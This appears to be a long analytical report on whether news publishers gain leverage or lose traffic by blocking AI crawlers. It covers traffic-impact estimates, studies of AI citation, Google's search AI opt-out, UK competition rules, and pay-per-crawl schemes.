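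Peyronnet notes that news can lose its value within hours, while encyclopedic text can stay useful for years. This makes a short delay costly in grounding and almost irrelevant in training. Suppose that an article's usefulness to an AI company halves every h hours, and that a copy appears on another site after d hours. A refusal then withholds this share of the article's total value:

```
q = 1 − 2^(−d/h)
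```

The table uses a half-life of 12 hours and the earlier bargaining example with v = 100, in which the price was 55q.

| Delay before a copy appears | Share withheld (q) | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.29 | 16 |
| 12 hours | 0.50 | 27.5 |
| 24 hours | 0.75 | 41 |

Without a deal, blocking was worthwhile for the publisher in that example only if q was at least 0.5, so a threat to withhold the article would be credible only if copies took at least 12 hours to appear. For an encyclopedia entry with a half-life of five years, a copy that appears a day later reduces q to about 0.0004. If a competitor publishes its own report instead of a copy, v falls by the proportion that q would have fallen, and q doesn't change.

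AI companies can also keep using a page after they fetch it. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use a page fetched for one person to answer other people's questions, and that answers can reflect an old version of the page for between 30 minutes and a day or more. One successful fetch can supply many answers, and a publisher that charges per fetch can't see how many, so it has difficulty estimating v.

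Publishers of frequently updated information are in a better position to demand continuing payment, because the AI company has to keep coming back for new copies. A stored recipe may be good enough for months, but a stored copy of a live election count soon becomes useless. Peyronnet's model assumes that publishers move towards such material, including live data and interactive tools, as AI search engines keep more of the value of publishers' pages. If they do, they may gain leverage over grounding, but they will produce less of the lasting text that future models could learn from.

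## What does blocking cost the publisher?

A publisher that refuses AI crawlers may also lose readers, for example because chatbots stop mentioning it. This loss is t in the bargaining model, and a large t makes the publisher's threat to keep refusing less credible. The main evidence on the size of the loss comes from Hangcheng Zhao of Rutgers Business School and Ron Berman of the Wharton School. They tracked traffic to large news sites before and after the sites disallowed AI crawlers.

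In *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, Zhao and Berman (2025) first estimated that blocking reduced large publishers' traffic by 23%. They lowered the estimate to about 7% in the April 2026 version, retitled *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*. A 7% loss of visits would hurt a business that sells advertising, but it is hard to explain how blocking could have caused it in 2023.

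### Thirty news sites and three measures of traffic

The main sample has 30 large sites, mostly news publishers such as CNN, The New York Times and the BBC, but also ESPN and the games site IGN. Zhao and Berman used old robots.txt files in the HTTP Archive, which records how websites change, to find the first week in which each site disallowed one of OpenAI's crawlers. Of the 30 sites, 24 blocked AI crawlers at some point. "Blocking" means a Disallow rule, not a server-level block. If a publisher later removed its rule, as some did in 2024, Zhao and Berman dropped its data from that week on.

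The traffic data come from three sources. SimilarWeb estimates each site's total visits worldwide. Semrush also separates direct visits from those that come through search or other channels. Comscore records desktop browsing by a panel of American households, so it excludes bots. This makes it a useful check, because blocking crawlers could reduce a site's measured traffic even if the site lost no human readers.

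The main analysis runs from November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, to May 2024, just before Google introduced AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results. Those answers could have reduced news traffic for reasons unrelated to blocking.

### Comparing sites that blocked at different times

Publishers added their rules in different weeks, so a researcher has to repeat the two-site comparison described earlier for each group that blocked at the same time. Economists call this staggered difference-in-differences. In an invented example, site A blocks AI crawlers in week 2, site B blocks them in week 3, and site C never does. The table gives their visits in thousands.

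| Site | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (blocks in week 2) | 100 | 93 | 88 |
| B (blocks in week 3) | 80 | 78 | 71 |
| C (never blocks) | 60 | 58 | 56 |

Between weeks 1 and 2, A loses 7, while B and C, which have not blocked yet, each lose 2. The estimated effect on A is therefore −7 − (−2) = −5. By week 3, C is the only comparison left. A has lost 12 since week 1 and C has lost 4, so the estimated effect on A is −8. Between weeks 2 and 3, B loses 7 and C loses 2, so the estimated effect on B is −5. The average of the three estimates is −6.

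Using A as a comparison for B in week 3 would be a mistake. A loses 5 that week, so B's block would seem to cost only 2. But A's loss includes 3 from its own block, which is still taking effect. Some older forms of difference-in-differences let in comparisons like this. Zhao and Berman used an estimator by the economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna that leaves them out. For sites that first block in week s, it calculates the effect in a later week w as follows:

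```
effect(s, w) =  average change from week s − 1 to week w
                at sites that first block in week s
             −  average change over the same weeks
                at sites that have not blocked by week w
```

Zhao and Berman applied this method to the logarithm of weekly visits, which let them compare proportional changes at sites of different sizes. They averaged the effects over the first six weeks after a block.

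The method needs two assumptions. The first, which economists call parallel trends, is that without any blocks the two groups' traffic would have changed by the same proportion, rather than by the same amount as in the version described earlier. The second, no anticipation, is that a block has no effect before the week it starts. If a publisher had stopped OpenAI's crawlers at its server a month before it edited robots.txt, some of the loss would be in the baseline and the estimate would be too small.

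### The April 2026 estimates

All three sources give a loss of 6–7%:

| Source | Estimate (logarithm) | 95% confidence interval | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −0.074 | −0.141 to −0.007 | −7.1% (−13.2% to −0.7%) |
| Semrush | −0.069 | −0.145 to 0.007 | −6.7% (−13.5% to +0.7%) |
| Comscore | −0.065 | −0.150 to 0.021 | −6.3% (−13.9% to +2.1%) |

Only the SimilarWeb interval excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. Zhao and Berman mark that estimate as significant at the 1% level, but an interval this close to zero is more consistent with a level of about 3%. The Comscore interval, the only one based purely on human readers, includes both a 14% loss and a small gain.

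Because the three sources agree, the result is unlikely to come from one company's way of counting visits. But all three cover the same sites and blocking dates, so anything else that reduced traffic at those sites in the same weeks would show up in all three.

The 7% estimate is also a net figure, so it already accounts for any visits that blocking brought back from readers who would otherwise have got their answers from a chatbot. If the estimate is right, t was larger than qc, the harm that blocking prevented, at least in visits over the first six weeks. An AI company would then have had reason to doubt that these publishers would keep blocking.

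It is less clear whether the loss lasts. When Zhao and Berman followed traffic for longer, the estimates stayed negative but were no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Readers may have returned, or the comparison may have become too noisy to detect a continuing loss.

The results for human readers also depend on the method. In an interim draft, Zhao and Berman used synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the comparison sites so that their earlier traffic moves like that of the blocking sites. The estimated effect of blocking was −0.127 in the SimilarWeb data but only −0.033 in the Comscore data, with an interval from −0.190 to 0.123. The Comscore estimate amounts to a loss of about 3%, give or take roughly 15 percentage points.

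There is no sign that blocking reduces traffic for smaller publishers. PPC Land reports an estimate of −0.069, or a loss of about 7%, for the 50 largest publishers by Semrush traffic, significant only at the 10% level. The estimate was −0.034 and not significant for publishers ranked 51 to 100, and positive for those ranked 101 to 500. The 7% figure comes from sites like CNN, so it is not evidence that a local newspaper would lose traffic by blocking.

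### Where the 23% and 14% came from

The first version reported a 23.1% fall in SimilarWeb visits and a 13.9% fall in Comscore visits. Both figures spread widely, and the abstract presented the second as a loss of "real consumer traffic". They shrank over the next two versions:

| Version | SimilarWeb | Comscore | Traffic data used |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | −23.1% | −13.9% | Monthly |
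| Interim draft | −9.8% | −9.4% (not significant) | Weekly, 12 weeks after blocking |
| April 2026 | −7.1% | −6.3% (not significant) | Weekly, 6 weeks after blocking |

PPC Land attributes the smaller estimate to a switch from monthly to weekly data and to updated methods. A shorter window would also give a smaller average if readers left gradually, so the first estimate was not necessarily a mistake. Still, a result that falls by two thirds when researchers change the window and the method is a weak basis for a publisher's decision. The result for human readers changed most, from a significant loss to one statistically indistinguishable from zero.

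### How well does the result hold up?

Zhao and Berman found that traffic at the blocking sites moved much like traffic at the comparison sites in the weeks before a block, even when they looked back 24 weeks. This supports the parallel-trends assumption, but it can't show how traffic would have moved afterwards without the block.

They also ran three placebo tests, which apply the same method to blocks that never happened. The first gave each blocking site a random false date from before its real block. The second gave false dates to sites that never blocked. The third did the same, but added the blocking sites' data from before their real blocks to enlarge the comparison group. Each test used 50 random draws.

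In the first and third tests, no draw produced a loss as large as the real estimate. If the real dates were no different from random ones, the real estimate would have about a 1 in 51 chance of being the lowest. The second test was much noisier and produced some negative estimates, none of them significant, which is unsurprising because only six of the 30 sites never blocked.

If something other than the block hurt these publishers in autumn 2023, when many of them were adding their rules, the first test would mostly miss it because its false dates all fall before the real ones. The analysis using the real dates would still pick up that harm. The second test could cover the right months, but only for the six sites that chose differently.

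Zhao and Berman also tested whether publishers blocked because they were already losing readers. They found no relationship between a fall in a site's traffic one week and its likelihood of blocking the next. This makes a quick reaction to falling traffic less likely, but a publisher could still have blocked because it expected a decline, or responded to one after months of discussion.

Finally, they compared each site's robots.txt file in the month before the block with the file in the month after. Of the 24 blocking sites, 19 had changed only their rules for AI crawlers. Of the other five, three News Corp sites had added rules for archive and other crawlers, Reuters had corrected a crawler's name, and ESPN had added a rule for an analytics bot. None of the 24 had changed its rules for Google's or Bing's search crawlers, so the publishers did not accidentally remove themselves from search.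 But this comparison could not detect a new paywall, a redesigned home page or a smaller marketing budget.

### Few sites and many coincidences

The sample has only 24 blocking sites, and they represent fewer than 24 independent decisions. MarketWatch, the New York Post and The U.S. Sun all belong to News Corp and made similar changes to their robots.txt files. If News Corp also changed its advertising or subscription strategy that season, the change could have affected all three sites at once. Treating them as independent probably makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

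The comparison group is also small and mixed. ESPN's traffic follows the sports calendar, while CNN's follows politics and breaking news. Such differences would mostly average out across hundreds of sites, but with only 30, a busy month at two or three comparison sites can look like a loss at the blocking sites. The problem gets worse over time, because each site that blocks leaves the comparison group. For the last publishers to block, the group was little more than the six that never did.

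The comparison sites may also have gained from the blocks, since Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mention a competitor when a publisher blocks them. If a publisher loses 4% while its comparison sites gain 3%, it would seem to lose about 7%. This overestimate is probably much smaller if the readers spread out across the whole web.

### How could a block act within six weeks?

The timing is harder to explain than the statistics. Most of the blocks date from mid-to-late 2023, and blocking GPTBot doesn't change models OpenAI has already trained, so any effect on training should take months or years to reach readers, not six weeks.

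A block on ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for live answers, could work faster. But AI products sent news sites few visits in 2023. In September 2026, *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) still described referrals from generative AI as small compared with search. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Meng Liu, 2026) cites research that found a referral in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries.

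SimilarWeb estimates that The New York Times had 6.73 billion visits in 2023, or about 129 million a week. A 7% loss would be about 9 million visits a week. For blocking to cause that loss, ChatGPT would have had to generate at least that many weekly visits to the newspaper, directly or indirectly, before the block.

Zhao and Berman think lost brand exposure is more likely to be the main cause of the fall in visits than lost clicks from AI products. On this account, a chatbot stops naming a newspaper that blocks it, so people are reminded of the newspaper less often and fewer of them later type its address into a browser. Counts of referrals from AI products would not include those lost visits.

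They point out that the fall in news sites' traffic before May 2024 was mainly in direct visits, not visits from search. This fits their explanation, but the break in traffic they identify came in early 2023, months before OpenAI published GPTBot, so direct visits were already falling for some other reason. It also seems unlikely that readers' memory of a major newspaper would fade so much in six weeks because one chatbot stopped naming it, especially if the underlying model had not changed.

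According to Meng Liu, a 2026 study by Yu-Kai Lin found that news sites fell in traffic rankings when they blocked OpenAI's search crawler but not when they blocked its training crawler, GPTBot. This is more plausible than a traffic loss from blocking GPTBot, because blocking it doesn't affect whether a site appears in ChatGPT's search answers. The finding also supports the decision of many publishers to block only training crawlers, since they would lose almost no traffic by doing so.

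Neither study covers the whole period that matters to a publisher deciding whether to block crawlers today. Far more people use AI search now than in 2023, so a publisher that refuses AI search crawlers now could lose more than Zhao and Berman estimate, even if their estimate is too high for 2023.

### Do AI products still cite sites that refuse them?

Blocking can reduce a publisher's exposure only if it leads AI products to cite the publisher less. Companies and researchers tested this in several 2026 studies, most of them by companies that sell marketing services or tools for appearing in AI answers. These companies have a commercial interest in persuading publishers and brands that AI citations matter.

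*Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often*, a study by the digital public relations software company BuzzStream, analysed 4 million citations that ChatGPT and three Google products gave in response to 3,600 prompts. Of the leading news sites that disallowed ChatGPT-User, 70.6% were still cited, as were 82.4% of those that disallowed OAI-SearchBot and 88.2% of those that disallowed GPTBot. CNBC disallowed all three and was still cited 1,298 times.

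These figures don't show that blocking has no effect, because BuzzStream gives no comparable figure for sites that allow the crawlers. A site whose citations fell from 10,000 to one would still count as cited. The data also combine several products, so a site that blocked ChatGPT-User may have appeared only in Google's answers.

BuzzStream also reports that about 95% of ChatGPT's citations came from sites that disallowed GPTBot. Its table lists 5,362 such citations, so the total must be about 5,600. The percentage therefore covers only citations to a small group of news sites, not everything ChatGPT cited. If nearly all of those sites disallowed GPTBot, the figure would automatically be about 95%.

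A larger study reached nearly the opposite conclusion for some products. ElBermawy (2026), in *The New Readers*, analysed 31 million citations that his company, Goodie, recorded between October 2025 and July 2026. Goodie sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers. The New York Times disallows all 13 major AI user agents that the study checked, and the products treated it very differently:

| AI product | Citations of nytimes.com |
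|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | 37,642 |
| Google AI Overviews | 8,007 |
| Perplexity | 4,303 |
| DeepSeek | 4,214 |
| Google AI Mode | 2,527 |
| Meta AI | 1,755 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 971 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 1 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 0 |
| Gemini (Google) | 0 |

Google's Gemini, which Google-Extended covers, never cited the newspaper, while AI Overviews and AI Mode, which are part of Google Search and not covered, cited it more than 10,000 times. This difference in coverage may also explain why 92.3% of the sites that disallowed Google-Extended appeared in BuzzStream's data, which included both search products.

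The zero for ChatGPT is harder to interpret. The New York Times is suing OpenAI, which gives OpenAI a reason to avoid the newspaper's articles regardless of robots.txt. One newspaper's result also can't show how ChatGPT treats others. The Associated Press disallows all of OpenAI's crawlers, yet ElBermawy found that 80% of the AP's citations came from ChatGPT, which he attributes to the AP's licence with OpenAI. Similar licences could explain why BuzzStream found some sites in ChatGPT's answers despite their blocks.

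Meng Liu provides the comparison that both studies lack, though only for AI Overviews. When sites that disallowed Google-Extended ranked in the top ten search results, AI Overviews cited them about 43% of the time, compared with about 48% for sites that disallowed no AI crawler. The Google-Extended rule doesn't apply to AI Overviews, so it can't have caused this gap. The two groups of sites differ in other ways, so a similar gap in ChatGPT citations might not be an effect of blocking either.

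Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* describes a test with 20 publishers, some of which disallowed the search tools' crawlers. Several chatbots seemed to bypass those preferences. The tools also cited syndicated and copied versions of articles. This can be the worst result for the original publisher, because its reporting still answers the question but the link sends readers to another site.

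Blocking rules can have effects that a publisher didn't intend. Editor and Publisher's *Your AI blocking rules are making editorial decisions* presents a study of 44 news sites and eight AI engines by the commercial firm Five Blocks. The firm's founder, Sam Michelson, argues that when a publisher's journalism is missing from an answer, the rules affect which sources replace it. This also harms readers if the replacements are less reliable.

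A citation is also worth much less than a visit, and most publishers have few citations to lose. In Goodie's data, news sites received less than 2% of all citations, and in its separate benchmark, the five most cited publishers received 66% of news citations. A publisher's size is a poor predictor of how often it is cited. Fox News is among the three most visited news sites but had 0.12% of news citations, while Forbes had 33%, largely because AI products favor rankings, comparisons and explanatory articles. A publisher of such material therefore has more exposure to lose by blocking than one of similar size that mainly reports the news.

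### What a publisher saves by blocking

One direct benefit of blocking is a lighter load on the publisher's servers. According to Deck, traffic from all bots combined now rivals traffic from human readers. AI crawlers made 4.2% of requests for web pages across Cloudflare's network in late 2025, PPC Land reports. A crawler that obeys robots.txt stops requesting the disallowed pages. A crawler blocked at the server may keep requesting them, but sending a short refusal takes less work than sending a full page.

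Blocking AI crawlers probably saves an ordinary news site little money. Suppose a site has 25 million visits a week, each visitor reads one page, and AI crawlers make 4.2% of all page requests. The crawlers would then fetch about 1.1 million pages a week. At 100 kilobytes a page and five cents a gigabyte, sending those pages would cost less than $6 a week. Even if AI crawlers fetched as many pages as human readers did, the cost would be $125 a week.

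Serving a crawler costs more if the server has to build each page on request, as with searches of a large archive, or if the crawler downloads images and video. A million requests in an hour can slow a site down for its readers, while the same number spread over a week might go unnoticed. Small sites with little spare capacity therefore have more to gain from blocking than the weekly average suggests, and Zhao and Berman found no loss of traffic for these sites.

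Publishers more often complain that they get little in return from crawlers. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who runs search engine optimisation at The Telegraph, says in Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites* that publishers block AI bots because "there's almost no value exchange". PPC Land cites Cloudflare data showing that Anthropic crawled 38,000 pages for every visit it sent to a website.

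That ratio is a good argument for refusing a training crawler, which doesn't send visitors. It is weaker evidence about AI search crawlers, because it combines crawling for different purposes. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* notes that Cloudflare also publishes a breakdown by purpose, which is more useful to a publisher deciding which crawlers to admit. A publisher that admits an AI search crawler can still lose most of the resulting visits without changing anything itself. According to PPC Land, ChatGPT's referrals fell by 52% from 21 July 2025, as OpenAI changed how it weighted its sources.

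A publisher can't measure the effect of blocking by comparing its traffic before and after, because news traffic is falling anyway. Abu-Fadel reports that US traffic to about 100 leading news sites fell by about 30% between November 2024 and August 2026. Some of that fall occurred because the US presidential election made traffic unusually high in November 2024.

If each visit to the site in the earlier example earns one cent, the site takes in $250,000 a week. A 7% loss would cost it $17,500 a week, far more than it would save on servers. The total would be $350,000 if the loss ends after 20 weeks and $910,000 if it lasts a year. The weekly cost would be $1,750 at one end of the SimilarWeb interval and $33,000 at the other. Zhao and Berman suggest that some publishers may accept such losses to strengthen their position in later negotiations. If Lin's finding is right, a publisher that blocks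 only training crawlers could wait for an offer without losing this revenue.

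## Why is Google harder to refuse?

A publisher can probably refuse OpenAI's training crawler without losing many readers. Refusing Google's crawler would lose it far more, because Googlebot collects pages for both ordinary search results and the AI answers Google shows with them. Until June 2026, a publisher couldn't keep a page out of those answers without damaging or losing the page's search listing. Google now has a setting that lets publishers opt out of the AI answers separately from search, but a publisher that uses it may lose visits without winning back the readers it has already lost.

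### Which control covers which use

The table lists four ways Google uses a page and how a publisher can refuse each. AI Mode is Google's conversational version of search.

| Use of the page | How to refuse before June 2026 | How to refuse now | What refusing costs now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search results | Noindex | The same | All visits from Google Search |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode | Nosnippet or noindex | The Search generative AI control | Links and visits from these features |
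| Gemini training | Google-Extended | The same | Nothing in Search, but the rule also refuses grounding in Gemini |
| Grounding in the Gemini apps | Google-Extended | The same | Citations in Gemini's answers |

Noindex is an instruction to leave a page out of Google Search. Nosnippet lets Google list the page but not show any text from it. Googlebot has to fetch a page to read either instruction, so a publisher that uses noindex to remove a page from search should not also disallow Googlebot in robots.txt.

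Google-Extended never covered search. At its launch, *An update on web publisher controls* (Romain, 2023) presented it as a way to manage whether a site helped improve Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini. To write an AI Overview, Google's systems can run several related searches for one question and use pages they retrieve from the Search index, according to Google's current guide for website owners. Googlebot collected those pages, and a Google-Extended rule doesn't remove them from the index, which is why AI Overviews kept citing The New York Times despite its refusal.

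Nosnippet kept a page out of AI Overviews, but Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* notes that it also removes the description under the page's ordinary search result. Searchers then see a bare title among competitors' fuller listings and probably click on it less often.

Blocking crawlers at the server doesn't separate search from AI either. Fox warns Cloudflare's customers that choosing "Block" for AI training also stops Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot from crawling their sites for search. Customers who want to refuse only training can choose "Disallow AI Training" instead. A publisher that blocks Googlebot also blocks Brave, the search engine that Claude uses, so it could disappear from Claude's answers too.

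### What leaving Google would cost People Inc.

People Inc., whose magazines include People and Food & Wine, blocks most AI crawlers but allows Googlebot. Google's share of the company's traffic fell from 54% to 24% in two years, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft deal signals pay-per-use path for AI access to People Inc. content*, and People Inc. executives blamed AI Overviews. By the second quarter of 2026, the share was about 21%. In August 2026, chief executive Neil Vogel told investors that the company would not block Google's crawler yet, saying "If we were to turn off AI, we would turn off search," according to Digiday's *People Inc. CEO*.

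The company's accounts suggest that leaving Google would still cost it too much. Revenue that depends on visits, mainly from advertising, made up 57% of its digital revenue that quarter. The other 43%, from sources such as events, licensing and social media, came to $125 million, so visits must have earned about $166 million. If every visit earned the same amount, Google's 21% of visits brought in about $35 million, or 12% of digital revenue. At Google's earlier share of 54%, the figure would be 31%. The cost of leaving, as a share of digital revenue, has therefore fallen by more than half, but the company has no assurance that Google would pay to get its pages back.

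A falling share of visits from Google can also overstate how independent a publisher has become. People Inc.'s visits from Google search fell by 40% in a year, and its total visits fell by 22%. If both figures cover the same sites, visits from everywhere else also fell, by about 15%, so the company came to depend less on Google because it lost visitors from Google without replacing them.

Advertising rates rose over the same year, so People Inc.'s revenue from visits stayed flat even though there were fewer of them. Each visit therefore earned about 28% more. On these figures, the revenue that People Inc. would lose by leaving Google fell by only about 23%, although visits from Google fell by 40%.

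AI answers already take some of the visits a publisher would lose by blocking Google, which reduces t, the publisher's loss from blocking. Its threat to leave therefore becomes more credible as its position gets worse. If Google's share of People Inc.'s traffic fell to 5%, leaving would cost the company only about 3% of its digital revenue. But by then it would have few search visits left to protect, and the main reason to block would be to get paid.

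### The new control

In January 2026, Google said it was exploring a way for sites to opt out of AI features in search. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* said any new control had to avoid "breaking Search" and be simple enough for website owners to use at scale. The following month, a senior Google executive called the opt-out a huge engineering challenge, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. Google began testing the control on 3 June, the same day the UK's competition regulator made such an opt-out compulsory. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reports that the control was available worldwide by 31 August.

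Google's opt-out for AI features in Search is a setting in Search Console, its dashboard for website owners, not a line in robots.txt. It covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles. A site that opts out gets no links or visits from these features, and Google can't use its pages as sources for their answers. Google's *Search generative AI control* states that the choice doesn't affect ranking elsewhere in Search. Opting out doesn't stop Google from training on the site's pages, so a publisher that objects to both uses must also block Google-Extended in robots.txt.

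Every site is included unless its owner opts out. Owners can choose differently for part of a site, such as an archive, if they register that part separately in Search Console. Controls for individual pages are due by 3 March 2027.

Vogel was right that blocking Google's crawler would mean leaving search. But when he spoke in August, some publishers could already leave AI Overviews without blocking the crawler, through a setting Google had not yet offered to every site.

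### Why a refusal that Google honors may bring no leverage

Google warns on its help page that content from other sites will still be available in its AI features and may look similar to the content of the site that opted out. A publisher can remove its own article from an AI Overview, but Google can still answer the question using a competitor's article.

PPC Land describes a randomized experiment with 1,065 desktop Chrome users in which AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by 39.8%. Suppose that a publisher would get 1,000 visits from a set of searches if there were no AI Overviews, and that the same cut leaves it with 602. Suppose also that 40 of the 602 come from links inside the AI Overviews. The publisher has three choices:

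| Choice | Visits |
|---|---|
| Stay in AI Overviews | 602 |
| Opt out of AI Overviews, while competitors stay in | 562 |
| Leave Google Search | 0 |

With the new control, a publisher that refuses loses 40 visits instead of 602. But it doesn't recover any of the 398 visits it had already lost, because readers still get an answer above the search results. If that answer is about as good as before, Google also loses little, so it can honor the refusal completely and still have no reason to pay the publisher to return.

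This would change if enough publishers opted out that Google stopped showing the answer or showed a noticeably worse one. Google's guide advises websites to produce "non-commodity" content, such as first-hand reviews, because people find it useful. Such content would also be harder for Google to replace if its publisher opted out.

Publishers that opt out may also lose more than the visits from links in AI answers. Google sometimes places Top Stories, its row of news articles, inside an AI Overview. NewzDash, which sells tracking tools to publishers, found this in 15.5% of the US trending-news results that included Top Stories, according to Search Engine Journal, but NewzDash has not published its sample size. Its founder expects publishers that opt out to lose those places, though Google has not confirmed this.

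Google has also reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opt out of AI Overviews (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). If so, a publisher that opts out could lose a payment, which would discourage refusals that might strengthen its bargaining position.

Spencer Cohen, a researcher at Oxford, and Todd Davies, a doctoral student in competition law and former Google engineer, argued in a paper before the control launched that an opt-out would neither protect publishers' business models nor give them a meaningful choice, Search Engine Journal reports. The example above supports their argument in the case of publishers whose articles are easy to replace. Speakers at a Press Gazette conference nevertheless urged publishers to try the controls. A site that gets few visits from AI answers would lose little by trying the setting,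 and could learn whether its ordinary search visits change.

### Does Google still send enough traffic?

Google argues that its AI features help websites find readers. Its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* says that people search more often and are more satisfied with AI in Search, and that Google has added more links within the answers. Google's *AI features and your website* adds that clicks from results pages with AI Overviews are "higher quality" because these visitors are more likely to spend longer on the site.

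In the same guidance, Google defends the link between Search and AI by saying that AI is integral to how Search works. It gives this as its reason for treating Googlebot rules as the control over crawling for both. In evidence to the UK Parliament, Google said Google-Extended was an effective way to refuse grounding in Gemini without leaving Search. That is accurate for Gemini, but publishers complain mainly about the answers in Search.

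Vogel made this complaint at a conference in September 2025, when he called Google the "worst guy" among AI companies. Roberts (2025), in *Google’s AI is the ‘worst’ for stealing content, says People CEO*, explains that blocking crawlers had given publishers some leverage over other AI companies, but that they could not block Google's crawler without becoming harder to find in search. Google declined to comment.

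Google claims that its AI features send websites billions of clicks a week, according to TechWyse's *Google Claims AI Search Features Send Billions of Weekly Clicks*. The claim is compatible with publishers' reports of heavy losses. AI Overviews have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, so two billion clicks a week would be less than one click per user a week. The total doesn't show how many clicks websites would have received without the AI answers. Longer visits could offset some of the loss, but with 39.8% fewer clicks, each remaining click would have to earn about 66% more to keep revenue unchanged.

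At first, publishers couldn't compare Google's claim with their own figures, because Search Console reported only how often their pages appeared in AI features. From 3 December 2026, Google had to report clicks from AI Overviews for UK users (Dobler, 2026, *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*). A publisher can use this figure to estimate what it would lose by opting out. But the figure doesn't include people who read the answer without clicking, so it can't show how many visits AI Overviews took away.

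### Competition cases in the United States and Europe

The tie between search and AI has come up in US antitrust litigation. Marie Haynes, a search consultant, summarises a court document from the government's case against Google and says it shows that publishers have little control over how AI companies use their content. The document also describes the Google Common Corpus, a collection of scraped web pages that supplies most of the training data for Google's AI. Google also uses some data from Common Crawl, but blocking only Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, does little to keep a publisher's text from Google. The study-help company Chegg and the magazine publisher Penske Media filed separate suits against Google in 2025, alleging that it uses its power in search to obtain content for AI answers.

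The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI in December 2025. It then sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's new AI opt-out, with answers due by 28 August 2026. Their answers may influence whether the Commission considers the opt-out sufficient, according to Stanciuc's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (2026).

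French publishers have since added to the pressure. Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026) reports that daily newspapers complained to France's competition authority in August. In October, five publishers' associations gave the Commission evidence from the French launch of AI Overviews on 22 July. A fine could reach 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue, according to Rijo's *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (2026). That risk gives Google a reason to improve its opt-out even if no single publisher can afford to leave.

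### The UK's binding rules

The UK has gone further by imposing rules on Google without having to prove that it broke competition law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Google has "substantial and entrenched market power" in search, which allows the regulator to set conduct requirements. On 3 June 2026, it required Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search. After consulting on the proposal, it added an opt-out from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for particular tasks. PPC Land reports that the requirement also covers Gemini and Vertex AI.

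The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also requires Google to explain how it uses publishers' content in AI, give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with that content, attribute it clearly and explain its approach to attribution. Most of these obligations took effect on 3 December. Google must publish a compliance report every six months for the first year.

A separate rule should make it harder for Google to punish publishers that opt out. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) makes Google rank ordinary results, including those within AI features, by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. Publishers can also raise concerns about major changes to ranking.

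These rules reduce what publishers lose by refusing Google, but they don't give publishers another source of search visitors. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) argued that the CMA's proposals as a whole were unlikely to bring new competitors into the search market, which made the publisher rule an important way to limit the effects of Google's power. If another search engine could replace most of the visits Google sends, a publisher could threaten to leave Google without risking so much of its income.

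The CMA expects the opt-out to help publishers negotiate content deals with Google, but it has not required Google to pay them. It is monitoring Google's changes to Search and says it may propose further measures to secure a "fair exchange of value".

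## Has blocking led to payment?

*Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare, reports that AI companies have signed more than 50 agreements with publishers since 2023. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers. Many of the publishers had refused AI crawlers first, and some say refusing helped them get better terms. But AI companies have also paid publishers that had not refused their crawlers, and most sites that block crawlers have no agreement.

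### How a server refuses a crawler or names a price

A server-level block doesn't rely on the crawler to comply, so the site's server or delivery network first has to identify each visitor. The simplest evidence is the user agent and the network address, but some systems also check technical details of the visitor's browser or how it moves through the site. If the server recognises an unwanted crawler, it usually returns a 403 "Forbidden" error. It can also show a CAPTCHA or serve fake content, as Liu and colleagues describe.

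Pay-per-crawl is another possible route to payment. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes Cloudflare's version, which lets a site allow, block or charge each crawler that Cloudflare can identify. A crawler that the site charges receives the code 402, "Payment Required", and its operator can then pay for the page or go without it. Cloudflare makes the sale and collects the money. The service has been in private beta since July 2025.

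All of this depends on identifying the crawler correctly, and anyone can copy a user agent. Web Bot Auth, a newer method, lets an operator sign its crawler's requests with a private key, so that a site can verify them with the matching public key. An IETF working group adopted the method as a draft standard in September 2026. It stops a scraper from posing as GPTBot, but a scraper that sends unsigned requests and imitates an ordinary browser may still get in. Chowdhury adds that a signed statement of purpose proves who made the statement, but not that it is true.

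### Cloudflare's change of July 2025

Accounts of Cloudflare's new default differ because the company's own announcements of 1 July 2025 described it differently. In *Content Independence Day* (2025), its chief executive promised to block AI crawlers unless their operators paid. According to the press release from Cloudflare (2025), the company would ask the owner of each new domain whether to allow AI crawlers. Existing customers could already block them with one click, and more than a million had done so since September 2024.

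Cloudflare's one-click block missed some AI crawlers when Liu and colleagues tested it on their own site. They sent requests under hundreds of crawler names, with the block off and then on, and found that it stopped 17 AI user agents but let through Applebot, OAI-SearchBot and DuckDuckGo's DuckAssistBot. Cloudflare did not publish the list of blocked crawlers, so customers could not easily tell which ones got through. At the time, only 107 of the 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites whose setting the team could determine had turned the block on.

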